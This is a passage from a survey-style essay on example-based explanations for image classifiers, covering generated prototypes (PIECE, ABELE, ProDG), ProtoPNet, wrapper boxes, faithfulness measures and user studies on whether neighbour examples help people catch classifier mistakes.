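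### Examples of the predicted class

PIECE can also stop just before the classifier changes its answer. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024), which compares methods for generating semi-factuals (the "even if" examples from the drink-driving case), describes the last image before the change as PIECE's semi-factual. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, the loop of a 9 opens until the digit looks rather like a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9.

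The semi-factual is an example of the predicted class, but it moves in the wrong direction for a hybrid. A hybrid 9 would have a more clearly closed loop than the input, while the semi-factual has a more open one. Kenny and Keane consider a semi-factual better the further it is from the input. They found on 60 digits that PIECE produced semi-factuals further from the input than two simpler methods did. They also found that images became less plausible as the changes grew.

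Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) present *ABELE* in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. It separately generates examples of the predicted class (*exemplars*) and of other classes (*counter-exemplars*). It uses an adversarial autoencoder, which adds a discriminator to the usual encoder and decoder. The discriminator tests whether a point in latent space could have come from real data.

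The program encodes the input and creates many latent points around it by repeatedly altering points and keeping the most useful ones. It discards those that the discriminator rejects, decodes the rest into images, and runs the classifier on each image. It then trains a small decision tree on the latent points to predict the classifier's outputs in this neighbourhood. The tree gives a rule for the input, such as "the first latent number is below 0.3 and the third is above 1", and rules for other classes that differ from it in as few conditions as possible. Finally, the program generates new random points. Those that satisfy the input's rule and pass the discriminator become exemplars, and those that satisfy one of the other rules become counter-exemplars.

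For a handwritten 9, one of the exemplars was very close to a 4, but its loop was still joined at the top. A counter-exemplar with a gap there was classified as a 4. Together they show where the classifier's boundary between 9 and 4 lies. ABELE also compares the input with its exemplars pixel by pixel and marks the areas that stay the same, which shows how far the image can vary within its class.

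Whether an exemplar is a hybrid depends partly on chance. The discriminator filters out unrealistic points but does not select for typical ones, so a 9 that is almost a 4 can pass. How similar the exemplars are to the input depends on the rule. In the ten-point example, a tree's rule might have only one condition, that the first feature is below 4.5. A point next to A1, at the far edge of the class, would satisfy it as well as one beside the input. A rule with many conditions would keep the exemplars closer to the input.

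Guidotti and colleagues could not test the images on people, so they classified each new image by its nearest exemplar or counter-exemplar. With up to four examples, ABELE's gave more accurate classifications than those chosen by MMD-critic or k-medoids, but MMD-critic did better with larger numbers. This suggests that a few generated images can represent the classes well, but it provides little evidence about whether they help someone understand a particular decision.

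ABELE could be adapted to generate true hybrids of the predicted class by using Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype. The program would average the encodings of the K nearest members of the predicted class and move the input partway towards that average. In the ten-point example with K = 3, the nearest As are A5, A6 and A4, and their average is (3, 2.47). The point halfway between the input and this average is (3.7, 2.73), which is more typical than the input but still close to it. For the X-ray, the result should show a child with a curved spine and clearer signs of pneumonia, provided the generator was trained on enough X-rays of children to produce one.

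### Prototypes without data

PIECE and ABELE need data to train a generator, and that data may be unavailable. A hospital, for example, may be allowed to share a classifier but not the X-rays used to train it. *ProDG*, by Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), needs no data from the user. It combines the trained classifier with FLUX.1-schnell, a pretrained model that generates images from text.

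An image classifier represents a picture as many *channels*, each a grid of numbers that shows where some pattern occurs. A single visual feature, such as the pattern of a tortoise's shell, is usually spread over several channels. ProDG therefore applies a rotation U to the channels, which is meant to make each new channel represent one feature. It reverses the rotation in the classifier's last step, so the predictions don't change.

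The program then looks for images that activate one channel and as little else as possible. It finds the place in the image where channel c is most active, and calculates

purity = (activation of channel c) / (length of the list of all activations at that place).

A purity of 1 means that only this channel is active there. For each channel, the program starts from the class name whose images have the highest purity. It then adjusts the numbers that represent this text inside FLUX to make the images purer. Two further terms keep the text close to the original name and make the images differ from one another. The program alternates between adjusting these numbers and improving the rotation.

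To explain a decision, ProDG picks the channels that contributed most to the predicted class, generates a few images for each, and draws a box around the most active area. The input affects the images only by determining which channels appear, so two very different tortoises that activate the same channels would get the same kind of images. ProDG's images are therefore typical examples of features, not hybrids, although people see them beside the input and look for similarities.

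Borycki and colleagues tested the images in an online questionnaire, using three inputs from a collection of everyday photographs and three from a collection of bird species. In one task, people saw two explanations, one that started from the names of strongly activated classes and one that started from random class names, and picked the one that matched the input. For everyday photographs, 73 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 57 and 59 per cent for two methods that take prototypes from real data. The share of correct answers was lower for birds.

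People also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the decision. ProDG had an average rank of 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. Borycki and colleagues call the difference between ProDG and InfoDisent significant but find "no significant connection" between ProDG and EPIC. A test based on the gaps between ranks cannot find the smallest gap significant but not the largest, so they probably described their result the wrong way round. They do not give the number of participants. At most, the rankings suggest that people liked ProDG's images about as much as InfoDisent's.

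The matching task has a deeper problem. An explanation that starts from the name "tortoise" will probably show a tortoise, because FLUX can already generate one. A person can then match it to a photograph of a tortoise even if the classifier relies on something else.

### Whose knowledge does the image show?

The same worry applies to every method that uses a generator. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia by a metal marker that one hospital places on its X-rays. This hospital treats the most severe cases, so the marker and cloudy lungs often appear together in the data. A generator trained on these data may add both when it produces a typical pneumonia case. A doctor who sees the clouding would conclude that the classifier relies on it, although the classifier uses only the marker.

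Van Looveren and Klaise's experiment shows that the classifier may contribute little. Their best-looking digits came from the version without the classifier's term. In that version, the classifier sorts the training data into classes and checks whether the new image has changed class, but the encoder and the prototype determine what the image looks like. This improves the examples' appearance but weakens the claim that they explain the classifier.

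A generator can also fail to produce some kinds of image. In *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) applied ABELE to a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight classes. They deliberately trained the generator separately from the classifier. At first it suffered from *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image however varied the data are, and they had to change the training to fix this. If nobody had noticed, a doctor might have thought that the classifier recognised only one kind of mole. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in ProDG. If FLUX has never learned to draw a feature, it may not show that feature even when the classifier relies on it. For a specialised field, they recommend a generator made for that field.

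Running the classifier on the finished image is a useful check, but it confirms only the class. In the X-ray example, the image would pass this check because it contains the marker, but the clouding would still mislead the doctor.

This objection applies less to PIECE, because it selects what to change inside the classifier and uses the GAN only to turn the result into a picture. Even so, many different pictures can produce nearly the same values in the last hidden layer, and the GAN's training influences which of them appears. The picture may also only roughly reproduce PIECE's target values.

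Misleading changes can arise even without a generator. The average of the input and A4, at (3.2, 2.5), lowers the second feature from 3 to 2.5 to make the example more typical, although the classifier ignores that feature. People expect a real example to differ from the input in irrelevant ways, but they may assume that a program made every change for a reason.

One remedy is to undo the changes one at a time. At (3.2, 2.5), the probability of class A is 0.79. Putting the second feature back to 3 leaves that probability at 0.79, but putting the first back to 4.4 lowers it to 0.52. A display could mark the first change as relevant and the second as serving only to make the example typical. This is harder with images, where a change may involve thousands of pixels that matter only in combination.

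Another option is to use the generated description to search for a real case. Keane and colleagues mention that an early version of PIECE replaced the exceptional features and then returned the training example closest to the result. The person then sees a real image with a known label, and the generator cannot add anything to it. But the closest match may be poor when no real example is both typical and similar, which is the reason for generating one.

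## Do the examples show what the classifier computed?

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues against explaining decisions by similar cases unless the classifier itself compares cases. Suppose a k-nearest-neighbour program calls a house expensive because four of its five nearest neighbours are expensive. Showing the owner these five houses then explains exactly how the program decided. Most classifiers don't compare cases. A neural network computes its answer by multiplying and adding numbers, and it doesn't use the training data after training. If a bank using such a network says "we refused your loan because these similar applicants defaulted", the applicants may be real, but the sentence misdescribes what the network did.

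Dodge describes a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One type of explanation showed how many defendants in the training data had exactly the same features as the current defendant, and how many of those had reoffended. For 16 per cent of the test data, fewer than half of the matching defendants had the label that the program predicted, so the explanation contradicted the decision it was supposed to support.

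He also objects that similar examples don't show the decision boundary. Among the ten points, a neighbour 0.4 away means little for an input at (2, 1.9), because no step of that size changes the class. For the input at (4.4, 3), a step of 0.4 to the right changes the class, but a display of the nearest neighbour looks much the same in both cases.

He also argues that distances mean less when the data omit important features. For example, two drivers of the same age and mileage may differ in how much they drink. This is a good reason to doubt the prediction, but it doesn't make the explanation unfaithful, since the classifier wasn't given data on drinking either.

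Kenny and Keane partly concede Dodge's main point when they describe their neighbours as closer to justification than to an account of the computation. Typical examples avoid Dodge's objection only if nobody presents them as the reason for a decision. "This is what most As look like" can be true however the classifier works, but "this is an A because it resembles A4" is the same kind of claim as the bank's sentence.

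### Consistency and sufficiency

Faithfulness can also be a matter of degree. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures of it. Let f(x) be the prediction for an input x, and e(x) the explanation for that input.

*Consistency* is the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same prediction:

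P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)).

*Sufficiency* is the probability that an input to which the explanation applies has the same prediction, even if that input got some other explanation:

P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′).

Suppose a program labels a photograph "savannah" and explains the label by pointing to a zebra. Consistency depends on the other photographs whose labels the program explains with a zebra. Sufficiency depends on every photograph that contains a zebra, including one whose label the program explains with a baobab tree. A system's overall score is the average over all inputs.

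We can easily check whether a photograph contains a zebra, but it is less clear when an example "applies" to an input. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest two answers: the example applies if it is the closest prototype to the input, or if it lies within some fixed distance of it.

The table shows the example that each of three displays would give for each of six new inputs to the ten-point classifier. A4 and B2 are the medoids of the two classes.

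| Input | Prediction | Nearest medoid | Medoid of the predicted class | Nearest training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | A | A4 | A4 | A3 |
| (2, 1.9) | A | A4 | A4 | A4 |
| (3.5, 2) | A | A4 | A4 | A6 |
| (4.4, 3) | A | B2 | A4 | A5 |
| (5.2, 3) | B | B2 | B2 | B1 |
| (6.2, 3) | B | B2 | B2 | B2 |

Suppose the classifier receives only these six inputs, each equally often. When each input is explained by its nearest medoid, the three that get A4 are all As, so each has a consistency of 1. The three that get B2 are one A and two Bs, so the A has a consistency of 1/3 and each B has 2/3. The average over all six inputs is 0.78. If an example applies to the inputs closest to it, sufficiency is also 0.78.

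The medoid of the predicted class has a perfect consistency of 1. Its sufficiency is 0.89, because B2 is also the closest medoid to (4.4, 3), which the classifier classifies as A. If B2 and A4 apply only to inputs within a distance of 1, sufficiency rises to 1, but A4 then applies to only one of the four inputs it is meant to explain.

The perfect consistency is weak evidence that the examples show what the classifier computed. Consistency measures how well the explanation reveals the prediction, and a labelled example of the predicted class always reveals it. A display that shows one fixed A for every predicted A and one fixed B for every predicted B scores 1, even if someone picks the two examples at random. A high score therefore doesn't answer Dodge, although a low one clearly indicates a problem.

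Nearest neighbours have the opposite problem, because each of the six inputs gets a different training example and there is nothing to compare. By the definition, consistency is 1, because each input agrees with itself. To estimate the measures from a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues leave out the input itself and give a score of 0 when no other input shares its explanation, so the estimate here is 0. They prove that when every explanation is unique, no sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful system from one that scores 0.5. Even when explanations repeat, the test may need a lot of data. When they used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves to explain itself, which is perfectly faithful by construction, they needed 4,300 cases before the estimate reached 0.9.

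Both measures also depend on which inputs are tested. Without the input at (4.4, 3), the nearest medoid would score 1 on both. A hospital that tests its explanations only on clear cases of pneumonia could get a high score without learning how the explanations perform on borderline cases.

### Which similarity measures depend on the classifier?

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) test similar examples more directly. They compare 14 ways to measure the similarity between an input and a training example, using images, text and tables.

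Their *model randomisation test* ranks all the training examples by similarity to an input, once with a trained model and once with a model whose weights are random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure fails the test because it depends little on what the model learned. This is their only test of faithfulness; the other two assess whether a person would find an explanation plausible.

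The *identical class test* requires the most similar training example to belong to the class the model predicted for the input. The *identical subclass test* randomly divides the original classes into two large groups and trains a model to tell the groups apart. If one group contains cats and frogs, the best example for a cat should be another cat, even though a frog has the same label. The table gives the results for seven of the measures.

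| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Same class (%) | Same subclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | failed | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | passed | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Cosine in the last hidden layer | passed | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | failed | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Influence | passed | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| RelatIF | passed | 77.9 | 65.9 |
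| Gradient cosine | passed | 99.6 | 75.3 |

Raw distances fail the randomisation test by definition, since they don't depend on the model. Combining all the hidden layers also fails, because on some datasets the rankings from the trained and random models had a correlation above 0.7.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the *gradient cosine*. The gradient of a training example is a vector of numbers that describes how training on that example would change each of the model's weights. The cosine compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, which explains much of its advantage over influence scores. Influence scores rank the same few examples highly for many inputs because those examples have extremely long gradients.

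For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine splits into two parts:

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

Here x and x′ are the features of the two cases, and r and r′ are their prediction errors, which are the predicted probabilities minus the labels (the input's own prediction serves as its label). With two classes, the first part is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. If all the features are positive, as they are for the ten points, every example with a different label gets a negative score. The gradient cosine then always passes the identical class test if the predicted class has any training examples. It works like a nearest-neighbour search restricted to the predicted class, so it could never show B1 as a warning beside the input at (4.4, 3).

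The formula also counts features that the classifier ignores. A training example of class A at (4.4, 0) would get exactly the same probability as the input at (4.4, 3), because the classifier uses only the first feature. If we treat the classifier's threshold as a third feature that always equals 1, the gradient cosine with the input is 0.83 for this example and 0.99 for A6, at (3, 2.4), even though the classifier is much more confident about A6 than about the input. Gradients show what the classifier would learn from a case, which can differ from what it uses to classify that case.

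So the gradient cosine's success mostly shows that its examples look sensible. Passing the randomisation test shows only that a measure distinguishes a trained model from a random one. The measure might still give nearly the same neighbours for two trained models when one recognises pneumonia by cloudy lungs and the other by a hospital's metal marker. Comparing the neighbours it gives for two such models would be a much better test of faithfulness.

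Hanawa and colleagues did not test typical examples, and two of their tests are poorly suited to them. A typical example of the predicted class always passes the identical class test. It will often fail the identical subclass test, because a typical "animal" can't be both a cat and a frog. The randomisation test would be more useful. A program could find the medoid of each class in the hidden layer of a trained network and of a random network, then check whether the medoids differ. Medoids based on raw values and the true labels would be the same for both networks, so they would fail this test.

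### Building the comparison into the classifier

A more ambitious reply to Dodge is to build a classifier that really does compare cases. The best-known attempt is *ProtoPNet*, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed for photographs of 200 bird species. It compares parts of an image with learned prototypes of parts, such as the head of a certain sparrow. There are ten prototypes per species, so 2,000 in all. To classify a photograph, the network works as follows:

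1. Its convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells and describe each cell by a list of numbers.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell, and turns it into a similarity: log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive number.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the image.
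4. For each species, the network multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up. It then converts the totals into probabilities.

If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. A few close matches can therefore outweigh many weak ones. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype of that species' head, and the wing had a similarity of 4.4 to a prototype of its wing. Both similarities counted directly toward the total for that species.

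Training has three stages. The first trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong answers and adds a *cluster cost*, which is low when every training image has a part close to some prototype of its own species, and a *separation cost*, which is low when the image's parts are far from other species' prototypes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the closest real part from a training image of the same species, so that people can see it. The third adjusts the weights in step 4 and pushes the weights that connect a species to other species' prototypes towards zero.

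ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same design, and it was more accurate with two of the six designs. This is a small loss in exchange for an explanation that is part of the computation. Deleting the woodpecker's head prototype would lower the woodpecker's total, but deleting a neighbour that a separate program retrieves after the decision would not.

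ProtoPNet's final sum is simple, but the earlier convolutional layers that produce the numbers for each cell are as hard to understand as those of any other network. A person who sees two patches side by side assumes that the network matched them because they look alike, but it may have matched them for another reason.

### When "this" doesn't look like "that"

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, show that this assumption can fail in both directions. They took a correctly classified photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched the bird's head with a prototype of a head, and added noise too faint for a person to see, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The network still classified the bird correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before.

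Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment matters more in practice, because nobody is likely to add such noise by accident. They compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces. A similar difference between classes could easily arise if a hospital collected X-rays of healthy and sick patients from different sources. The trained networks gave compressed test images high similarity scores with sensible-looking prototypes. The scores dropped sharply when the researchers supplied the same photographs without compression, although people could hardly see a difference.

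The match was partly due to the compression, but ProtoPNet's display showed only one bird's head beside another. ProtoPNet's arithmetic was correct, yet the person would still have formed a false belief about what the network used. Neighbours from a wrapped or ordinary network could mislead people in the same way, because they also depend on hidden-layer values that people can't see.

Hoffmann and colleagues present their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training the networks on altered images made them more robust but less accurate.

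### Learned prototypes need not be typical

ProtoPNet calls its learned parts prototypes, but they may not be typical of their class, because the separation cost favours distinctive parts. If several species of sparrow have the same brown wings, a brown wing is typical of each species, but the separation cost penalises it as a prototype for any of them. A rare yellow stripe unique to one species could be penalised less. The same preference for distinctive features made A1 the typical example by confidence. The cluster cost counteracts this preference, since every image needs to match at least one prototype, but ten prototypes that each cover a small part of the class can satisfy it.

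Some prototypes show background instead of the bird. Chen and colleagues found that this was usually the case when a prototype's closest matches came from several species, and they removed such prototypes automatically. Their method doesn't remove background that appears with only one species. If one species of gull always appears over water, a patch of water may work well as a prototype for classifying it. That prototype would faithfully explain the decision and help people find the flaw, but it wouldn't show what the gull looks like.

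In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) describe further problems. Models with a fixed number of prototypes per class learn many near-duplicates. Medical models learn many irrelevant prototypes, and the box that marks a match is sometimes in the wrong place. ProtoTree is a related model that sends an image through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. It matched one bird to several prototypes with similarities between 0.960 and 0.993, although people might see little resemblance.

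Researchers have proposed many repairs:

- To reduce duplicates, some models share prototypes between classes or delete those that add little. With too few prototypes, however, a single one may come to represent several things at once.
- *PIP-Net* learns prototypes that agree better with what people see as the same part, and can decline to answer when nothing in the image matches. On X-rays of fractures, some of its prototypes corresponded to types of fracture that doctors recognise.
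- *ProtoConcepts*-style displays show several patches for each prototype, so that a person can work out what they have in common. *LucidPPN* adds information about colour, but not about shape or texture.
- Some methods ask people to remove misleading prototypes, or train a second model on people's preferences and use it to reselect and retrain them.

Most of these repairs make a prototype easier to understand, but none requires it to be typical. A simple way to check typicality would be to count how many images of the class contain a close match for each prototype. If a yellow stripe appears in 5 per cent of a species' photographs, the display could show that figure.

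Repairs based on human preferences can also make an explanation less faithful, even as they make it more pleasant. This happens if people delete a patch of water from the display but the network still relies on water. To avoid this, the network must stop using the prototype and be retrained without it.

### Replacing the last layer

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, offer a simpler way to build in the comparison. They train a language model on a classification task as usual, run all the training texts through it, and store the values from the layer before the output. They then replace the output layer with a simpler classifier, the *wrapper box*, which makes the decision from these values. The wrapper box can be k-nearest neighbours, a decision tree, or *L-means*, which groups the training texts into a few clusters and gives each new text the label of the closest cluster centre.

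K-nearest neighbours uses the similar examples to make its decision, at least in the last step of the computation. L-means uses typical examples in the same way, since a cluster centre represents the texts around it. Su and colleagues compared both methods with three original models on detecting offensive statements and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy with k-nearest neighbours was always within 1 per cent of the original. L-means did slightly worse, losing up to 2.8 per cent, which is still a small loss for a classifier that reduces the whole training set to two or three centres.

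These explanations are faithful to the wrapper box, not to the network it came from, and the two can give different answers. For the input at (4.4, 3), a wrapper that takes a vote among the three nearest neighbours assigns class A, as the original classifier does. With five neighbours, three of which are Bs, it would assign class B, and so would L-means with one centre per class. A hospital therefore can't use a wrapper to explain decisions its network has already made. To get faithful explanations, it has to let the wrapper make the decisions from now on.

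A wrapper's explanation is also complete only if it shows every example that voted. Su and colleagues describe three options. A system can use many examples and show them all, which overwhelms people; use many and show a few, which is less faithful; or use only a few, which may reduce accuracy. If the few examples shown would suggest the wrong label, they propose showing the nearest examples whose majority label matches the prediction. This avoids confusion by leaving out some of the votes against the prediction, but a person needs to see those votes when the decision is close.

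Another weakness of L-means is that a cluster centre is an average of hidden-layer values and has no text of its own. The system instead shows the texts closest to the centre, each of which had only a tiny effect on the result. Su and colleagues measured something close to this effect by removing training examples until the wrapper changed its decision. For offensive statements, the median number of removals was 211 with k-nearest neighbours and 6,377 with L-means, from a dataset of 9,900 statements. On the other task, the medians were about 78 and 140,523.

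So even when the classifier relies on typical examples, the particular ones a person sees hardly matter, and others could take their place. The nearest neighbours matter more, though 211 is still far more than anyone would look at. These figures also understate how much the training data matter as a whole, because Su and colleagues removed the examples only from the wrapper, after the network had already learned its hidden-layer values from all of them.

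### Which examples have the better claim?

If a classifier decides by comparing a new case with others, the faithful examples are the ones it uses in that comparison. These may be similar examples, typical ones, or learned parts that are neither. Similar examples have a practical advantage because a k-nearest-neighbour wrapper can show real cases that each counted towards the decision, and can show all of them when k is small.

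For an ordinary network, no example describes the computation, but some reflect it more closely than others. Similar examples come closer if the program measures similarity inside the network and takes account of which values affect the class, as COLE-HP does. They should also include neighbours with other labels. Neighbours chosen by distance in the raw input space don't reflect the computation.

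Typical examples can show which cases the classifier treats as alike if they are chosen using a distance taken from the model, such as the one for random forests. This information is about the class as a whole, so most of it would be the same for any input with the same prediction.

A hybrid is usually less similar to the input than an example chosen only for similarity, so it is less connected to the particular decision. The exception is a classifier that compares inputs with typical prototypes, because the prototype that contributes most to the decision is then typical, fairly close to the input and part of the computation. The case for hybrids being faithful is therefore strongest in models like ProtoPNet, provided that someone checks that the prototypes are typical and that the resemblance people see is the one the network measures.

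Generated hybrids are the weakest evidence of what the classifier computed, because they also depend on the generator. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, suggest a partial remedy for images decoded from a classifier's hidden layer. They propose running the same input through an autoencoder of the same design that had no training in classification, and attributing only the differences between the two images to the classifier.

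## Do the examples help people catch the classifier's mistakes?

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a program has to decide whether to believe it. Faithful examples may not help, because an example can reflect how a network reached a wrong answer and still make that answer look right. To find out what helps, researchers give people a mixture of correct and wrong predictions and record which they accept.

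In nearly every experiment, participants see an input, the predicted class and usually some examples, and judge whether the prediction is right. In some experiments they answer yes or no, and in others they rate their agreement that the prediction is correct from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong prediction or rejecting a correct one. A display that only makes them more suspicious will reduce the first kind and increase the second.

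### Why a close neighbour can hide a mistake

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of an Elegant Tern, a seabird, that a network classifies as a Caspian Tern. To explain the prediction, a program searches the Caspian Terns in the training data and shows the ones most like the bird in the photograph. They look convincing because the program picked them for their resemblance. Some Elegant Terns might match even better, but the program doesn't show them. A typical Caspian Tern might have a noticeably thicker bill than the bird in the photograph, which would reveal the mistake.

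Typical examples can make people doubt a correct prediction when the input is unusual for its class.

The program chooses the examples using only the input and the predicted class, so it shows the same ones whether the prediction is right or wrong. They can help people catch mistakes only if they tend to look less like the input when the prediction is wrong. Nearest neighbours won't differ in this way if the classes closely resemble each other, nor will typical examples if the members of a class vary so much that many correctly classified inputs also look unlike the typical ones. So neither kind is likely to be better for every dataset.

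### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 161 people on photographs from ImageNet and 159 on those from Stanford Dogs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them everyday objects, and Stanford Dogs has 120 breeds. Everyone saw the network's prediction and its confidence. One group saw no further explanation. Three groups also saw a heatmap, which highlights certain areas of the input, and another group saw the three training images of the predicted class nearest to the input. At least 30 people used each display, and each person answered 30 questions that counted towards the results.

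| Shown with the prediction and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet (%) | Correct judgements, dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Heatmap from GradCAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Heatmap from extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the neighbours were significantly better than two of the heatmaps, but Nguyen and colleagues report no significant advantage over confidence alone. On dogs, the neighbours were significantly worse than confidence alone.

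This is probably because different ImageNet classes usually look different. When the network classified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, even the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. But the nearest dogs of the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the input.

A third of the images were *adversarial*, meaning the researchers had altered them very slightly to make the network misclassify them. Neighbours did harm mainly on altered images of dogs. For ordinary dog photographs, Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results by how often each kind of image occurs in the dataset. On this measure neighbours were the best display, at 82.88 per cent, slightly ahead of an automatic rule that accepted any prediction with at least 50 per cent confidence (81.14 per cent). But the weighting favours displays that make people accept more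 predictions, because the network classified 71 per cent of ordinary dog photographs correctly and with high confidence.

In the unweighted results, two-thirds of the images had wrong predictions, so a person who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67 per cent, better than any group did on dogs. People were generally too willing to accept the classifier's predictions, and the neighbours made them more so.

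Before each question, everyone, including the group without an explanation, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three training images that the network had placed in it with at least 90 per cent confidence. If typicality means confidence, as it does in *EUCA*, these are roughly typical examples. The experiment therefore tested adding similar examples to typical ones. People who saw both scored higher on everyday objects and lower on dog breeds.

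In a follow-up with machine-learning researchers, six people who saw neighbours on ImageNet scored 76.67 per cent, close to the public's 76.08 per cent. Five who saw GradCAM heatmaps scored 68.00 per cent. Knowing how a nearest-neighbour search works seems to make little difference, though six people are too few to be sure.

### Marking the parts that match

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tried to make neighbours more informative by marking which parts match. They tested each display with about 60 people per dataset, using ImageNet and photographs of 200 bird species.

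Their plain display came from a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. The 20 training images nearest to the input voted on its class, and people saw up to five of those that had voted for the winner. *CHM-Corr* adds a comparison of parts:

1. It finds the 50 training images nearest to the input.
2. It divides the input into 49 patches and looks for the corresponding patch in each of the 50 images.
3. It keeps the patches of the input that seem important, and scores each training image by the total similarity of its five best-matching pairs.
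4. The 20 images with the highest scores vote on the class.
5. People see the five best images from the winning class, with boxes around the five matching patches in each.

*EMD-Corr* works similarly but matches patches with a different method. One other group used an ordinary network and saw its confidence but no neighbours. The table shows the results for birds, where half of the predictions were wrong.

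| Display | Wrong predictions rejected (%) | Correct predictions accepted (%) | All judgements correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 41.22 | 89.87 | 65.50 |
| Plain neighbours | 33.22 | about 96 | 64.75 |
| Neighbours with matching parts (CHM-Corr) | 53.45 | 85.99 | 69.72 |

(The 96 per cent follows from the share of all predictions that people rejected, which was 18.47 per cent.)

The plain neighbours had voted for the prediction, so they were part of the computation, but people who saw them caught the fewest mistakes. The display left out every neighbour that had voted for another class, and seeing those votes might have helped people realise that the decision was close. In one case, the classifiers behind both displays mistook a phoebe, a small bird, for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the wrong answer, while all three who saw the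 matching parts rejected it.

Each group in the table judged a different classifier's predictions on different images, so some of these differences may come from the images. Two other groups allow a fairer comparison because they saw the neighbours CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr chose, but without the boxes. Hiding the boxes lowered the score from 69.72 to 65.72 per cent for CHM-Corr and from 67.64 to 64.12 per cent for EMD-Corr, and both drops were significant. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people rejected more mistakes because the neighbours were more varied and because some boxes showed irrelevant background. Variety alone can't be the explanation, since the neighbours were just as varied without the boxes.

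On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. The group that saw no neighbours scored highest, at 81.56 per cent, compared with 75.76 per cent for the group that saw plain neighbours. This contradicts the earlier ImageNet result, although different classifiers and images could explain the discrepancy.

Boxes can also make a mistake look better. Kenny and colleagues asked their 163 participants to rate 24 wrong predictions, each shown with one neighbour. Half of the neighbours had a box around the matching part. For four ambiguous images in one of the two sets, the average rating was 3.04 with a box and 2.83 without. This is weak evidence, because the researchers picked the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test. Still, it makes sense that the effect would depend on what is in the box, since a box around the lemons on a pie makes the label "lemon" more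 reasonable, while a box around a patch of grass makes any animal label less convincing.

### Adding neighbours from rival classes

*Probable-class nearest neighbours*, the method that gives *PCNN* its name, let people compare the predicted class with other likely classes. For each of the classes that the classifier rates most probable, the program finds the training image nearest to the input and shows it with the class name. For the tern, people would see one Caspian Tern, one Elegant Tern and one bird from each of three other species. For the input at (4.4, 3), they would see A5 and B1, at distances of 0.4 and 0.6.

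These are still similar examples, and none needs to be typical. But people can now ask which class fits best, instead of only whether the predicted class fits.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on bird classification with 60 people from their own university. Of these, 33 saw the five nearest neighbours from the predicted class, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most likely classes. Each person judged 30 predictions, drawn from a pool of 300 correct and 300 wrong ones.

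| Display | Wrong predictions rejected (%) | Correct predictions accepted (%) | All judgements correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours from the predicted class | 22.28 | 90.99 | 54.55 |
| One neighbour from each of five classes | 49.31 | 79.78 | 64.58 |

People who saw rival classes caught more than twice as many mistakes but also rejected more correct predictions. About 71 per cent of rejections were right in both groups, even though the group that saw rival classes made more than twice as many. General suspicion alone wouldn't explain this, because if half of the predictions are wrong, random extra rejections will be right only half the time. The slides *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* report a smaller gain for dog breeds, from 63.55 to 69.21 per cent.

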